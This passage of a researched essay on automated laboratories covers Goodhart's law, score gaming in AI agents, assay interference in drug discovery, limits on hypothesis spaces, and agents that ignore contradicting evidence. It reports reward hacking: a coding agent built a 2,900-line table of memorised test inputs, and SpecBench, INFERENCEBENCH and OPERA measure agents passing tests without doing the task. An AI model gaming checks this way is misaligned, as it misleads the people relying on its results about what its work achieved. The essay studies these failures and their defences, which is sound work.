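The program that evolved the radio had no information about the computers in the room and simply kept the circuits that scored highest. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes a worse guide once someone optimises for it. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), Manheim and Garrabrant divide the law into four variants. In the regressional variant, the highest score partly reflects good luck, as does the best of a thousand noisy readings. In the extremal variant, the search reaches conditions where the score and the aim no longer rise together. In the causal variant, the search changes the score by a route that bypasses the aim, as happened with the radio. The adversarial variant requires an agent that exploits the score for its own ends.

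A language-model agent can exploit a score in this last way because it can read the scoring program or work out the rule from feedback. One coding agent, asked to write a compiler, instead wrote 2,900 lines built around a table of memorised test inputs. An evolutionary search could find such a trick by chance, but an agent can recognise that the tests are fixed and write the table on purpose.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* concludes from earlier research that the gap between score and result comes from the score, not from the optimiser's intentions, and that it widens as optimisation continues. It cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent rewarded on a limited set of measures must neglect the qualities those measures omit. Looking for dishonest agents is therefore not enough, since an honest agent will also improve the score without improving the result if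 the score rewards that.

### OPERA's optical experiments

Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, measured how often language-model agents raise a score without improving the physical result. Their agents worked on three optical tasks, choosing one action at a time within a fixed budget. The researchers separated three kinds of information. L1 is a set of physical checks, each measuring how far the observations depart from a condition they should meet. L2 is the visible score. L3 is the physical performance, which the researchers calculated afterwards by comparing the result with a reference, such as the true shape of a surface. The agents never saw L3 or the reference.

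| Task | What the agent chooses | Physical checks (L1) | How the score (L2) could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam shaping | Masks that bend laser light into a pattern | Mismatch with the target pattern, and light outside the intended area | It could rise as light moved outside the area |
| Structured-light 3D reconstruction | Patterns to project onto an object, and steps for computing its shape from camera images | Unusable depth measurements and incomplete coverage | Coverage could rise without any more valid depth measurements |
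| Interferometry | Shifts between light waves, and the method for reading the resulting fringes | Disagreement between the fringes and the measurement model | It misled less often, because a better fit usually meant a better reconstruction |

Four language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, made 7,486 valid decisions on 90 problems. Some received only the score, and others also received the checks. The researchers also varied the instruction. They counted a decision as a score increase without physical improvement if the score (L2) rose by more than its tolerance, based on repeat measurements, while the physical measure (L3) did not improve by more than its own tolerance.

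| Instruction to the agent | Score only | Score and physical checks |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next valid action | 23.6% | 0.9% |
| Put an immediate rise in the score first | 39.0% | 1.9% |

These are percentages of all decisions, including those that left the score unchanged or lowered it. Among decisions that raised the score, the share that did so without improving the result must have been at least as high. The agents behind the 39.0% had been told to put the score first, so that figure is not evidence of deceit. The 23.6% is more worrying for a laboratory because those agents had no such instruction.

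In structured-light reconstruction, following the score was worse than guessing. The researchers copied the simulator's state at a number of decisions and tried the agent's choice and five alternatives. Agents that saw only the score picked the action with the largest physical improvement 2% of the time, compared with about 17% for a random choice. Agents that also saw the checks picked it 34% of the time. The audit covered only three groups of problems for this task, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

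The content of the checks mattered, not just the amount of feedback. In 270 further test problems, agents with the checks reached the physical target and stayed there in 75.8% of cases. Agents using four alternative strategies did so in 33.9% to 60.1% of cases. One of these strategies gave the agent meaningless numbers that resembled the checks. Another control, which added all the violations into a single figure, reduced the rate of empty gains from 39.5% to 11.6%, while showing the checks separately reduced it to 2.3%. A likely reason is that in a sum, progress on one condition can hide a violation of another.

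A simple fixed rule that used the same checks but no language model did almost as well as the agents. Across all conditions, it used 0.9% more of the available budget. It was slightly better on familiar problems and slightly worse on altered ones. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the checks, not from the intelligence of whatever uses them.

All of these decisions took place in simulators. Xu, Zheng and colleagues then froze selected protocols and ran them on three real instruments, without returning the results to the agent. In the main structured-light test, the selected protocol needed on average 60.0% of the projection budget, compared with 95.8% for a standard sequence of patterns. An independent laser microscope scan served as the reference. In beam shaping, the spots were somewhat wider on the instrument than in the simulator, at 0.67 compared with 0.59 on a scale where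 the target was 0.50. The protocols carried over to hardware reasonably well, but it is still unknown how often an agent would game a score on a real instrument.

Agents could game the score more often with real instruments than in simulations. Bird and Layzell point out that a simulation contains only the influences its makers thought relevant, and nobody simulating an oscillator would have included the nearby computers whose radio signals their circuit picked up. But a real instrument is slower than a simulator, so an agent would have fewer chances to find a gap between the score and the result.

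### Compounds that fool an assay

Drug discovery has dealt with a version of this problem for decades. A screen tests thousands of compounds to find a few that block a particular enzyme. The equipment usually can't detect this directly, so it measures a signal that depends on the enzyme's activity, such as light or colour. A compound can change the signal without acting on the enzyme in any useful way. Some compounds clump into tiny particles that capture proteins indiscriminately, and others interfere with the chemistry that produces the signal. Clotrimazole, an antifungal drug, clumps and inhibits three unrelated enzymes, according to *A Collection of Useful Nuisance Compounds (CONS) for Interrogation of Bioassay Integrity* (2024).

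In one screen, nearly all the hits were compounds that inhibit an enzyme by forming clumps. *A high-throughput screen for aggregation-based inhibition in a large compound library* (2007) describes a test of 70,563 compounds against beta-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from penicillin and related antibiotics. The screen found 1,274 inhibitors, but 1,204 of them (95%) were sensitive to detergent, which breaks up the clumps. *Comprehensive mechanistic analysis of hits from high-throughput and docking screens against beta-lactamase* (2008) followed up the other 70. Twenty-five were beta-lactams, the family that includes penicillin. Twelve reacted with proteins indiscriminately, and the remaining 33 either clumped or gave results that the researchers could not reproduce. None was a specific, reversible inhibitor, the kind a drug chemist would most like to find.

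More measurements of the same kind would not have solved the problem, because an interfering compound can give results as reproducible as a real drug's. The screen had already tested every compound at seven or more concentrations, and when the researchers bought 31 of the compounds again and retested them, 29 behaved as before. The researchers later found two modest but real inhibitors in the same library by using a computer model to pick 16 compounds and testing them at higher concentrations. X-ray structures confirmed that both bound as predicted.

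*Identifying SARS-CoV-2 antiviral compounds by screening for small molecule inhibitors* (2021) shows the difference between repeating a test and changing it. The researchers retested 33 compounds against an enzyme that the virus uses to unwind its genetic material. Under the original conditions, 27 still inhibited the enzyme. The researchers then added detergent, replaced the DNA in the test with RNA, and raised the concentration of ATP, the enzyme's fuel, to a more realistic level. Only five of the 27 inhibited the enzyme as strongly as before. Some of the other 22 may still be real inhibitors, since extra ATP can outcompete a compound that binds in the same place.

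Compounds can also distort signals based on light. Many assays use luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, to measure another enzyme's activity. A compound that inhibits luciferase dims the light whatever it does to the intended target. Auld, Southall and colleagues tested more than 70,000 samples directly on luciferase in 2008 and found that about 3% inhibited it. *Identification of Novel Trypanosoma cruzi Proteasome Inhibitors* (2019) describes a search for drugs against the parasite that causes Chagas disease, in which a luciferase assay gave 372 hits from 18,098 compounds. The researchers suspected interference, so they repeated the assay and added a counter-screen, a separate test for compounds that interfere with the luciferase signal. After both steps, 180 hits remained.

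Interfering compounds can account for most of a screen's hits even when they make up only a few percent of the library. Suppose a library contains 100 true actives, which the assay detects 80% of the time, and 1,000 interfering compounds, which it mistakes for actives 50% of the time. The screen then returns 80 real hits and 500 false ones, so only 14% of the hits are real. Most hits are false because there are ten times as many interfering compounds as true actives, even though the assay flags a smaller share of them.

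Suppose a second assay, based on a different physical principle, passes 90% of the real hits and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 72 real hits and 25 false ones, so 74% of the list is real. If the second assay used the same reporter as the first and passed 80% of the false hits, 400 of them would remain and only 15% of the list would be real. The improvement comes from the two assays making errors on different compounds.

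False hits do more harm in a closed loop. A company that screens a fixed library can discard them, but an optimiser uses hits to decide what to test next. If it learns from the 580 hits before anyone runs the second assay, 86% of its positive examples will be molecules that interfere, and it will propose more like them.

### Measured rates in software

Researchers have measured metric gaming more often in software, where tests are easy to run. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data reader to an entire operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests, which checked each feature separately. The researchers withheld a second set of tests that combined the same features, as real use would. An agent's gap is the percentage of visible tests it passed minus the percentage of withheld tests it passed.

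Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still had gaps of about 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its search. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none reached zero, and longer searches did not reliably close them. Zhao and colleagues call every positive gap reward hacking, which is a broad use of the term, because a program whose features fail to work together may just be unfinished.

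*INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) uses a narrower definition. Agents had two hours to speed up a server that runs a language model, and the rules banned tricks such as returning prepared answers or secretly swapping in a smaller model. An AI judge flagged 11 of 180 runs (6.1%) for breaking such rules. People audited 50 runs and found that the judge had missed one violation and wrongly flagged none.

These percentages measure different things, so they do not show whether optics is safer than software. OPERA counts individual decisions, SpecBench measures the shortfall in finished programs, and *INFERENCEBENCH* counts runs that broke a rule. Together, they still suggest that rule-breaking is much rarer than work that passes the test but does not achieve the task's purpose, so a laboratory that checked only for rule-breaking would miss the larger problem.

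### Weighing the defences

Freezing the score, as in the NMR campaign, is the easiest defence, but it would not have stopped the circuits that became radios, which scored well without altering the formula. Freezing can also keep a reward in place after it is no longer needed. Layzell rewarded strong noise to get the search started, and he could have dropped that reward once the circuits began to oscillate.

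Physical checks work well when people know what the score leaves out, but they don't help with omissions nobody has noticed. In OPERA, they removed about 95% of the score gains that didn't reflect better results, using readings the experiment was already producing. They also reduced, but did not eliminate, a related failure in which an attempt reaches the target and later falls below it. In altered interferometry problems, this happened in 12 of the 40 attempts that reached the target with the checks.

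Withheld tests can catch gaps that nobody has identified, because they measure the result directly. *INFERENCEBENCH* let agents run an evaluation script during development, then used different data for the final score. OPERA's researchers tested 53 new agent-written procedures that ran without error, and 11 failed the physical tests. These tests were easy to run because the simulator contained the right answer. A laboratory looking for a new material has no such answer to withhold, so it must use a separate, usually slower measurement as the reference.

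Orthogonal measurements are therefore the most useful defence in a real laboratory. *E-GuARD* (2025) describes counter-screens and orthogonal assays as routine in drug discovery, but costly and not always practical for large libraries. It favours software that predicts which compounds will interfere, so laboratories can save the expensive tests for doubtful cases. A laboratory can also change the experiment's surroundings. Switching off the nearby computers would have exposed the evolved radio at once, but someone would first have had to suspect them.

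### Who writes the checks

Machines can run all of these defences, but deciding which ones to run has so far depended on people. The detergent test for clumping compounds exists because chemists had worked out that compounds clump. Xu, Zheng and colleagues say that moving OPERA to a new instrument means defining and validating a new set of checks, and that their framework doesn't remove the need to know the instrument. The framework does put that knowledge where others can inspect it. This kind of human review differs from reading results one by one, because an expert writes a good check once and the laboratory can apply it to every later experiment.

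Experts can also try to fool an assay before an optimiser does. *A Collection of Useful Nuisance Compounds* offers a set of compounds known to interfere with assays, including five that clump. If clotrimazole, which clumps, appears as a hit against an enzyme it shouldn't affect, the assay needs detergent or a second test. Language models could also suggest checks, since their training data covers clumping and luciferase, but they would be most likely to miss kinds of interference that nobody has described yet.

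A check loses some of its value once the optimiser can optimise against it. In the invented screen, the second assay let through only 5% of the interfering compounds. Suppose the optimiser now designs new molecules that resemble everything that passed both assays, which includes 25 interfering compounds as well as the 72 real actives. If half the interfering compounds in its next batch pass the second assay and nothing else changes, the batch yields 72 real hits and 250 false ones. The share of real hits falls from 74% to 22%, even though both assays are still as accurate as before for the compounds they were tested on.

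OPERA does not show how much less reliable its own checks would become under optimization, because its agents saw them during short campaigns and nobody trained a model to satisfy them. Training on experimental results, as Periodic Labs intends, would put far more pressure on such checks. A laboratory can slow the decline by keeping one measurement out of the search loop and using it rarely, since every change made in response to that measurement gives the search some information about how to pass it. Once the measurement stops being reliable, the laboratory has to find another that fails in a different way.

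## When the right explanation was never proposed

Even an experimental score that nobody can game only ranks the candidates it is given. The food-colouring robot, for example, could never have found a recipe that needed a fourth dye. Better instruments or more replicates do not add candidates.

### Where the limits come from

People usually fix the hypothesis space before a campaign starts. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, closed-loop laboratories typically search an experimental space, optimise objectives or learn how conditions relate to outcomes. Each task starts from a list of ingredients and ranges, a set of explanations the software can represent, and an objective.

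The list of ingredients and ranges is the easiest limit to see. In the protein project, for example, GPT-5 could use the reagents it suggested only after staff had bought them. You can often tell from the results that a range is too narrow. If the furnace settings stop at 1,000°C and the best samples all come from 1,000°C, a higher temperature is worth trying. A missing ingredient is harder to detect this way because every recipe lacks it, so the results contain no sign of its effect.

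Software also limits which explanations a laboratory can consider. The A-Lab's predictions, for instance, contained no disordered crystals. A flexible surrogate model has this problem too, because it can account for a result only through its inputs, which may not include the room's humidity.

Which results count as interesting depends on the objective. *Operationalizing Serendipity* (2025) points out that penicillin and radioactivity were accidental discoveries, made by people who recognised that an unexpected result mattered. It warns that automated experiments designed for efficiency can easily miss such discoveries. If software had scored Alexander Fleming's dishes by how well the bacteria grew, it would have marked the mouldy one as a failed sample.

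### Growing sure of a false answer

Experimental results can mislead a system whose list of explanations omits the correct one. Suppose the software compares two explanations of a reaction. Explanation A predicts a positive result 60% of the time, and explanation B predicts one 20% of the time. The reaction actually gives a positive result 90% of the time, as predicted by the true explanation, which is not on the list.

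The software starts with equal odds and applies Bayes' rule. Each positive result multiplies the odds of A over B by 0.6/0.2, or 3, and each negative result multiplies them by 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. After five positives in a row, the odds are 3⁵ = 243 to 1, so the software gives A a probability of 99.6%. The true explanation produces five positives in a row 59% of the time, so this result would not be unusual.

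More data further raise the probability the software assigns to A. The true explanation gives 18 positives in 20 trials on average, and that result raises the odds of A over B to about 97 million to one. The arithmetic is correct, since A predicts the data better than B does. But the probabilities on the list must add up to 100%, so whatever B loses goes to A.

The mistake shows up only when someone tests whether A fits the data at all. A predicts 12 positives in 20 trials, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 2.2. Eighteen positives is 2.7 standard deviations above that prediction, and A would produce 18 or more only about 0.4% of the time. Comparing A with B could never have shown this. The test also needed the extra trials, because A produces five positives in five trials 8% of the time, which is too often to raise much suspicion.

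A programmer can build this test into the comparison by adding a catch-all option, under which the true rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The catch-all gives every possible count from 0 to 20 the same probability, 1/21 or 4.8%. Explanation A gives exactly 18 positives a probability of 0.3%, so the result favours the catch-all by about 15 to 1. The software would then indicate that something was missing from its list, but a person or an agent would still have to think of a mechanism that works 90% of the time.

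Testing absolute fit doesn't catch a wrong explanation that is flexible enough to match the data. If A's rate were adjustable, fitting it would give 90%, and A would match the data perfectly. In the simulated heating experiments of *SciResearch-Eval*, a model with missing physics fitted the data almost exactly but gave the wrong conductivity. Predicting the results of a new kind of experiment is a harder test, because a model fitted to one set of conditions may fail under another.

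### Explanations that no experiment can separate

Sometimes the right explanation is on the list and the laboratory still cannot identify it. Xu and colleagues state when this happens. Let *R* be the record of the next trial, *H* the history of the campaign so far and *a* the action the laboratory takes. Two mechanisms, *θ* and *θ*′, are indistinguishable if

*p*(*R* | *H*, *a*, *θ*) = *p*(*R* | *H*, *a*, *θ*′)

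for every action the laboratory could take after every history it could reach. In words, both mechanisms always give the next record the same probability.

The probability of a whole campaign is the product of these terms and the probability of each action the software chose. The software chooses using only the recorded history, so its choices have the same probability under both mechanisms. Each trial therefore multiplies the odds between the mechanisms by one, and the odds never change, no matter how many experiments the laboratory runs or how well it chooses them.

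The faulty dispenser described earlier is such a case if there is no balance. Regular chemistry with a dispenser that delivers too little half the time would produce the same pattern of coin flips as random chemistry with an accurate dispenser, so a thousand more trials would not tell the two apart.

The two accounts differ in their assumptions about the apparatus as well as the chemistry. Xu and colleagues caution that the equation depends on a particular model of the apparatus. When that model is uncertain, a changed response, a short delivery and a drifting detector can compensate for one another. Weighing, blank samples and reference samples each rule out some of these combinations. Choosing between accounts that fit the data equally well requires a new measurement, a new intervention or an extra assumption. Without one, the claim should stay unresolved.

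Explanations whose predictions differ only slightly can be almost as hard to separate. If two mechanisms predict readings one unit apart and each reading has a random error of five units, the laboratory needs 100 repeats to reduce the standard error to half a unit. If the instrument also has a constant error of unknown size, 100 repeats may still not separate them.

### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

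AI could also narrow the range of hypotheses scientists consider before they run any experiments, by steering them towards certain questions. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which Bisht and colleagues cite, provides the main evidence. The study analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and used a language model to find the 310,957 (0.75%) that used AI.

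The researchers turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. A single unusual paper can change this measure, but papers that used AI were also more concentrated on a second measure, which depends on how evenly the papers are spread. This pattern appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

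Papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues examined why AI use clusters in some areas. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority explained almost nothing, but the amount of available data seemed to matter a great deal.

*When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In most fields, the share of papers in the top five topics is 20 percentage points higher among papers that use AI than among those that don't. Neither result proves that AI caused the concentration, since scientists who already work on data-rich topics have the most reason to use AI. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation. Most of their data also come from the decades before language models.

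Both studies compare AI papers with other papers rather than measuring whether science as a whole has narrowed. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined that broader question in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and measuring how much the terminology of randomly paired papers differed. In physics and mathematics, the difference hardly changed. In computer science, it fell steadily, starting long before language models became popular in late 2022.

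Bekkerman and colleagues found that much of the apparent sharp narrowing in health and life sciences after 2022 came from standard statements about licences, data and authors' contributions. When they removed 105 such phrases, the trend came much closer to the flat ones in physics and mathematics. These results don't contradict the *Nature* study, because AI papers could be narrower than others but too few to change the average.

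Economic theory suggests that AI's effect on how novel research is may depend on how capable the AI is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises models by Gans in which AI fills gaps between things scientists already know. Weak or moderate AI makes work in familiar areas easier, so scientists do more of it. Only sufficiently capable AI leads them to more novel research. The paper also mentions evidence from particular research settings that AI can draw attention to less-explored areas.

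### How varied the models' hypotheses are

A laboratory might ask several language models for hypotheses to widen its list. Bisht and colleagues tested this with 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. Each model read 50 materials papers and 52 biology papers and, ten separate times for each paper, proposed a new hypothesis to extend it. The researchers estimated the number of distinct ideas in each set of ten hypotheses, using a statistic that equals one if all ten are identical and ten if they have nothing in common.

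| Source of the ten hypotheses | Distinct ideas, materials | Distinct ideas, biology |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one paper | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Ten models, one paper | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Asking ten models instead of one therefore added less than one distinct idea. The similarity scores behind these figures have a maximum of 1, which means the software treats two texts as identical in meaning. For the materials papers, hypotheses from different companies' models scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from a single model and 0.39 for hypotheses about different papers.

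These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different ideas about the same paper should look. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, examined an earlier study that inspired the test and used the same software to compare texts. They found that answers to the same prompt typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. Those prompts were not scientific, so this range is not an exact benchmark, but it means that a score of 0.64 does not show that two hypotheses are the same.

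Schaeffer and colleagues still found considerable repetition. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. The answers contained 36 other comparisons, 26 of which appeared only when a model offered several metaphors at once. Changing the prompt also reliably increased the measured diversity. For a laboratory, this suggests asking a model for several competing explanations instead of the single best one.

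Comparing AI ideas with human ones requires ideas that people had in a similar situation. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, identified four to eight earlier studies behind each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and natural science. They gave the titles and abstracts of those studies to nine language-model systems and asked each for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the human and AI ideas, including its own, into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method.

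Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the AI ideas were motivated by a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Combining existing approaches was the main method in 23% to 39% of the AI ideas and 5% of the human ones. The human ideas also had more varied motivations, equivalent to about six equally common kinds out of a possible seven, compared with three to four and a half for the models.

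The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between human and AI ideas. The prompt told the models to look for gaps across several papers, which encourages proposals that connect those papers. The human ideas also came from thousands of research teams, while each set of AI ideas came from one model. But adding more models would help only if they favoured different kinds of idea, and all nine favoured the same kinds. Stronger models have since appeared and may behave differently.

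### Ways to widen the search

The simplest method is to look for results that none of the proposed explanations explains well. Liu's microscopes already set aside measurements that do not fit the expected shape. SciLink, described in *Operationalizing Serendipity*, goes further and uses several agents to turn microscope data into claims, then search the scientific literature to see whether each claim is new. Bisht and colleagues propose that an agent keep an explicit network of hypotheses and add new ones when it finds an anomaly. A literature search can show that a finding is unfamiliar, but not whether it is a real discovery or was caused by an instrument fault such as a dirty lens.

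Another approach changes the system's objective to finding results unlike those it has already seen. *A curious formulation robot enables the discovery of a novel protocell behavior* (Grizou, Points and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that makes oil droplets in water, which propel themselves and serve as crude models of early cells. The robot had no target to optimise. With the same number of experiments, it observed about ten times as much variety in the droplets' behaviour as a random search did. The work also revealed that the droplets respond suddenly to slight changes in temperature, and the researchers then identified six kinds of motion.

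This is good evidence that software can find behaviour its makers had not specified. The robot still worked with the ingredients people gave it, and it could detect variety only in what its instruments recorded. Searching for novelty also rewards some faults, because a blocked nozzle can produce a droplet unlike any other, so such a system needs controls at least as much as an ordinary optimiser does.

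Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, try to find ideas that make sense but that researchers are unlikely to propose. They broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring concepts. One model learned which concepts fit together in a paper, and another learned which combinations existing researchers were likely to think of, judging from their past work. The system ranked all 3.35 million possible sets of three concepts by

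(1 − *β*) × coherence + *β* × unavailability,

where both quantities are on a common scale and *β* sets how far the search moves away from familiar ideas. With *β* at 0.7, the top 300 sets were more varied than 300 chosen by Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human experts rated the resulting ideas as highly, on average, as those from the best of the other methods.

Artiles and colleagues also trained the system on papers from before 2025 and checked its choices against papers published in 2025. When it selected less than 1% of the possible combinations, it found ones that later appeared 35.9 times as often as random selection would have. For combinations classed as strictly novel, the best figure was 3.24 times. The system seems much better at predicting a field's next steps than at predicting novel combinations, and it can never propose a concept outside its set of 273.

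A laboratory can also expand what it can physically test. GPT-5 did this by requesting reagents, and the Chalmers system did it by selecting aminoadipate based on its data, although the stockroom's contents still limited its choice.

New kinds of measurement may matter even more. Hao and colleagues argue that AI should help scientists gather data in areas that have little, and they cite King's robot scientist Adam as an example of the experimental capacity they mean. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a summary of their project, also calls for AI "tuned to surprise". If scarce data keep AI out of some areas, a closed-loop laboratory could help reverse the narrowing by producing more data, provided someone chooses to use it in those areas.

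A wider search also produces more false leads. If each wrong explanation has a 5% chance of fitting the data by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten wrong explanations will fit. With 100 wrong explanations, the chance is over 99%. The laboratory must therefore use more of its experiments to test the explanations that survive.

### Whether reviewers widen the list

Human review cannot supply a missing explanation if reviewers can only reject the ones they are given. Reviewers also need the authority to propose another explanation or order a different experiment. The A-Lab's critics helped because, besides calling the original fits poor, they named the known compounds that could have produced its X-ray patterns.

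Human reviewers can also have the same blind spots as the software. Artiles and colleagues argue that every research community thinks of some ideas easily and overlooks others almost entirely, and that language models inherit this bias from the literature. Experts resisted Shechtman's five-fold pattern for years, for example. Bisht and colleagues, who want people to stay involved, acknowledge that scientists rarely attempt long, risky projects because incremental ones are better for their careers.

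The choice of reviewer therefore matters. A chemist from the same speciality may know which competing explanations others have already tested, while someone from another field may suggest one that the speciality has never considered. Asking reviewers for their own explanations before they see the software's list would stop the list from limiting their thinking. Reviewers could also concentrate on results that fail a test of absolute fit, because the laboratory already has evidence that something is missing there.

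Nobody has measured how much a single reviewer would add in this way. The variety that Chen, Zhao and Cohan found in human research came from thousands of teams with different training, equipment and interests. One scientist asked to comment on every campaign in a laboratory might have habits as narrow as one model's.

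## Whether AI agents change their minds when results contradict them

A laboratory can have the right explanation on its list and a sound measurement that favours it, and still go wrong because the agent in charge carries on as before. An ordinary optimiser cannot do this, because a formula fixes how each result changes its predictions. Suppose its surrogate model predicts a yield of 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the experiment gives 40%. The new prediction is

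80 + (10² / (10² + 5²)) × (40 − 80) = 48.

The agent's prediction moves four-fifths of the way to the new result, no matter how many papers supported the old figure. It would move just as far if the result were wrong because the flask had leaked.

A language-model agent receives the result as text, added to its instructions and earlier notes. No formula determines what it does next. It can revise its hypothesis, explain the result away or ignore it. Unlike the formula, it can also consider whether the flask was at fault.

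### Whether results affect the next experiment

Researchers can test whether an agent uses its results by giving it false ones. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) had agents search recorded data for genes that produce a chosen effect in cells when switched off. The agents picked 128 genes in each of five rounds. In a second version, the researchers shuffled the results so that each gene was shown with another gene's outcome. Across five datasets, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, found an average of 53 genes with the chosen effect when given true results and 54 when given shuffled ones. Their choices seem to have come from the model's prior knowledge of genes. On most of the datasets, standard optimisers also beat agents built on two small open models.

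A newer model, Claude Opus 5, did not clearly gain from repeated feedback either. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) replayed 36 sets of protein measurements, releasing 96 results per round for six rounds. Opus 5 adjusted the settings of a statistical model that predicts how well each mutated protein works. In one condition, Opus 5 read a new report every round and could revise its settings. In the other, it made a single recommendation in the first round, and the statistical model then simply refitted itself to each new batch. Some of Opus 5's changes improved the predictions, but the two conditions differed by 0.0005 (95% interval −0.012 to 0.013) on a scale where 1 means finding as many of the best proteins as possible.

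Some laboratories may therefore prefer to have other software adapt to the results. In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) let a language model choose genes for the first three of ten rounds, then switched to a program, trained on 1,349 past screens, that adapted to the results. On 20 later screens, the combination found 5.67 times as many hits as random choice would, and more than either part did alone. These tests were also replays of recorded experiments. Edwards and colleagues say that earlier studies conflict on whether language models adapt to feedback.

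### What agents did in 25,000 runs

Counting hits shows whether results changed an agent's choices, but not how it reasoned about them. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined that reasoning in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. Others required hypotheses, such as identifying the metals dissolved in a simulated solution by adding reagents and watching for colours and solids.

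The researchers sampled traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent wrote and did, and marked each point where the agent formed a hypothesis, ran a test, obtained evidence or changed a belief.

| What the trace contained | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the agent gathered and then did not use | 68% |
| A claim that the agent never tested | 53% |
| No change of belief at any point | 71% |
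| A change of belief after a refutation | 26% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

The 26% is a share of all traces, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent, so it doesn't mean that agents rejected three out of four refutations. Only 29% of traces contained any change of belief, which suggests that when agents changed their minds, a refutation was usually the reason. Unused evidence was most common in the routine tasks, at 82%, where much of a program's output may not matter. It was 60% in the tasks that depended on hypotheses, where ignoring evidence is harder to justify.

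Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the traces, although it was also one of the models tested. On a sample of 25 traces, it agreed with human experts 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other.

Ríos-García and colleagues also measured how much an agent's success depended on the base model and how much on the scaffold, the software that prompts the model and passes it the results of its tools. In their statistical analysis, the model's reasoning ability, which they measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold accounted for 1.5%. They compared only two scaffolds, and neither forced the agent to test or revise anything, so a better scaffold could still have a larger effect. They also tried starting agents partway through a successful run. One or two steps from that run were enough to improve results in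 routine tasks, but in the tasks that most depended on hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

### Evidence withdrawn or reversed

An agent can also reach the right answer without using its evidence. Zhang and Li (2026) tested for this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* with 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. For each question, they edited the data files to make three kinds of versions and used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that each edit had the intended effect. The same agents then worked on every version.

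| Version | Example of the edit | Correct response | What the Claude agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence kept | Reorder the cells and rename their labels | Give the same answer | Changed their answers no more often than when they repeated the original task |
| Evidence withdrawn | Delete the gene in question | Change the answer or report that the data cannot decide | Reported the problem in 35% of runs, but usually gave the original answer anyway |
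| Evidence reversed | Move the gene's activity to another type of cell | Switch to the answer the data now support | Switched in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30% |

After the evidence was gone, the Claude agents still scored an average of 77% against the original answer key, which gives half credit for some incomplete answers. This score includes credit for answers that matched the key even though nothing in the data supported them. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data but chose it anyway, as "the only option left".

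The multiple-choice format explains part of this, since the agents had to pick one of the answers. When Zhang and Li added an "insufficient data" option, the credit after withdrawal fell by more than half.

Agents don't have that excuse when the evidence is reversed, but keeping the old answer could still be sound reasoning. If an agent starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the textbook gene and the data favour another gene by 20 to 1, the textbook gene is still favoured by about 5 to 1. A biologist might reach the same conclusion and suspect a labelling error. However, in most runs where the agent kept the old answer, it never mentioned a conflict. Agents followed the data only slightly more often, in 67% of runs, when the reversal was biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types.

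Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. Evidently the agents could analyse the data, but what they remembered about the genes had sometimes kept them from following it. If the same happens in laboratories, experiments will correct an agent least on the claims that researchers have published with the most confidence.

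More capable models did not do better on this test. The Claude agents answered 95% of the original questions correctly, but they also responded to both the withdrawal and the reversal only 41% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, the most capable of the three, scored 35% on this stricter measure, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 56%. Part of Haiku's lead came from changing its answer after the withdrawal without saying why, so it may have changed its answers more readily without being more careful.

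### Agents that check their own work

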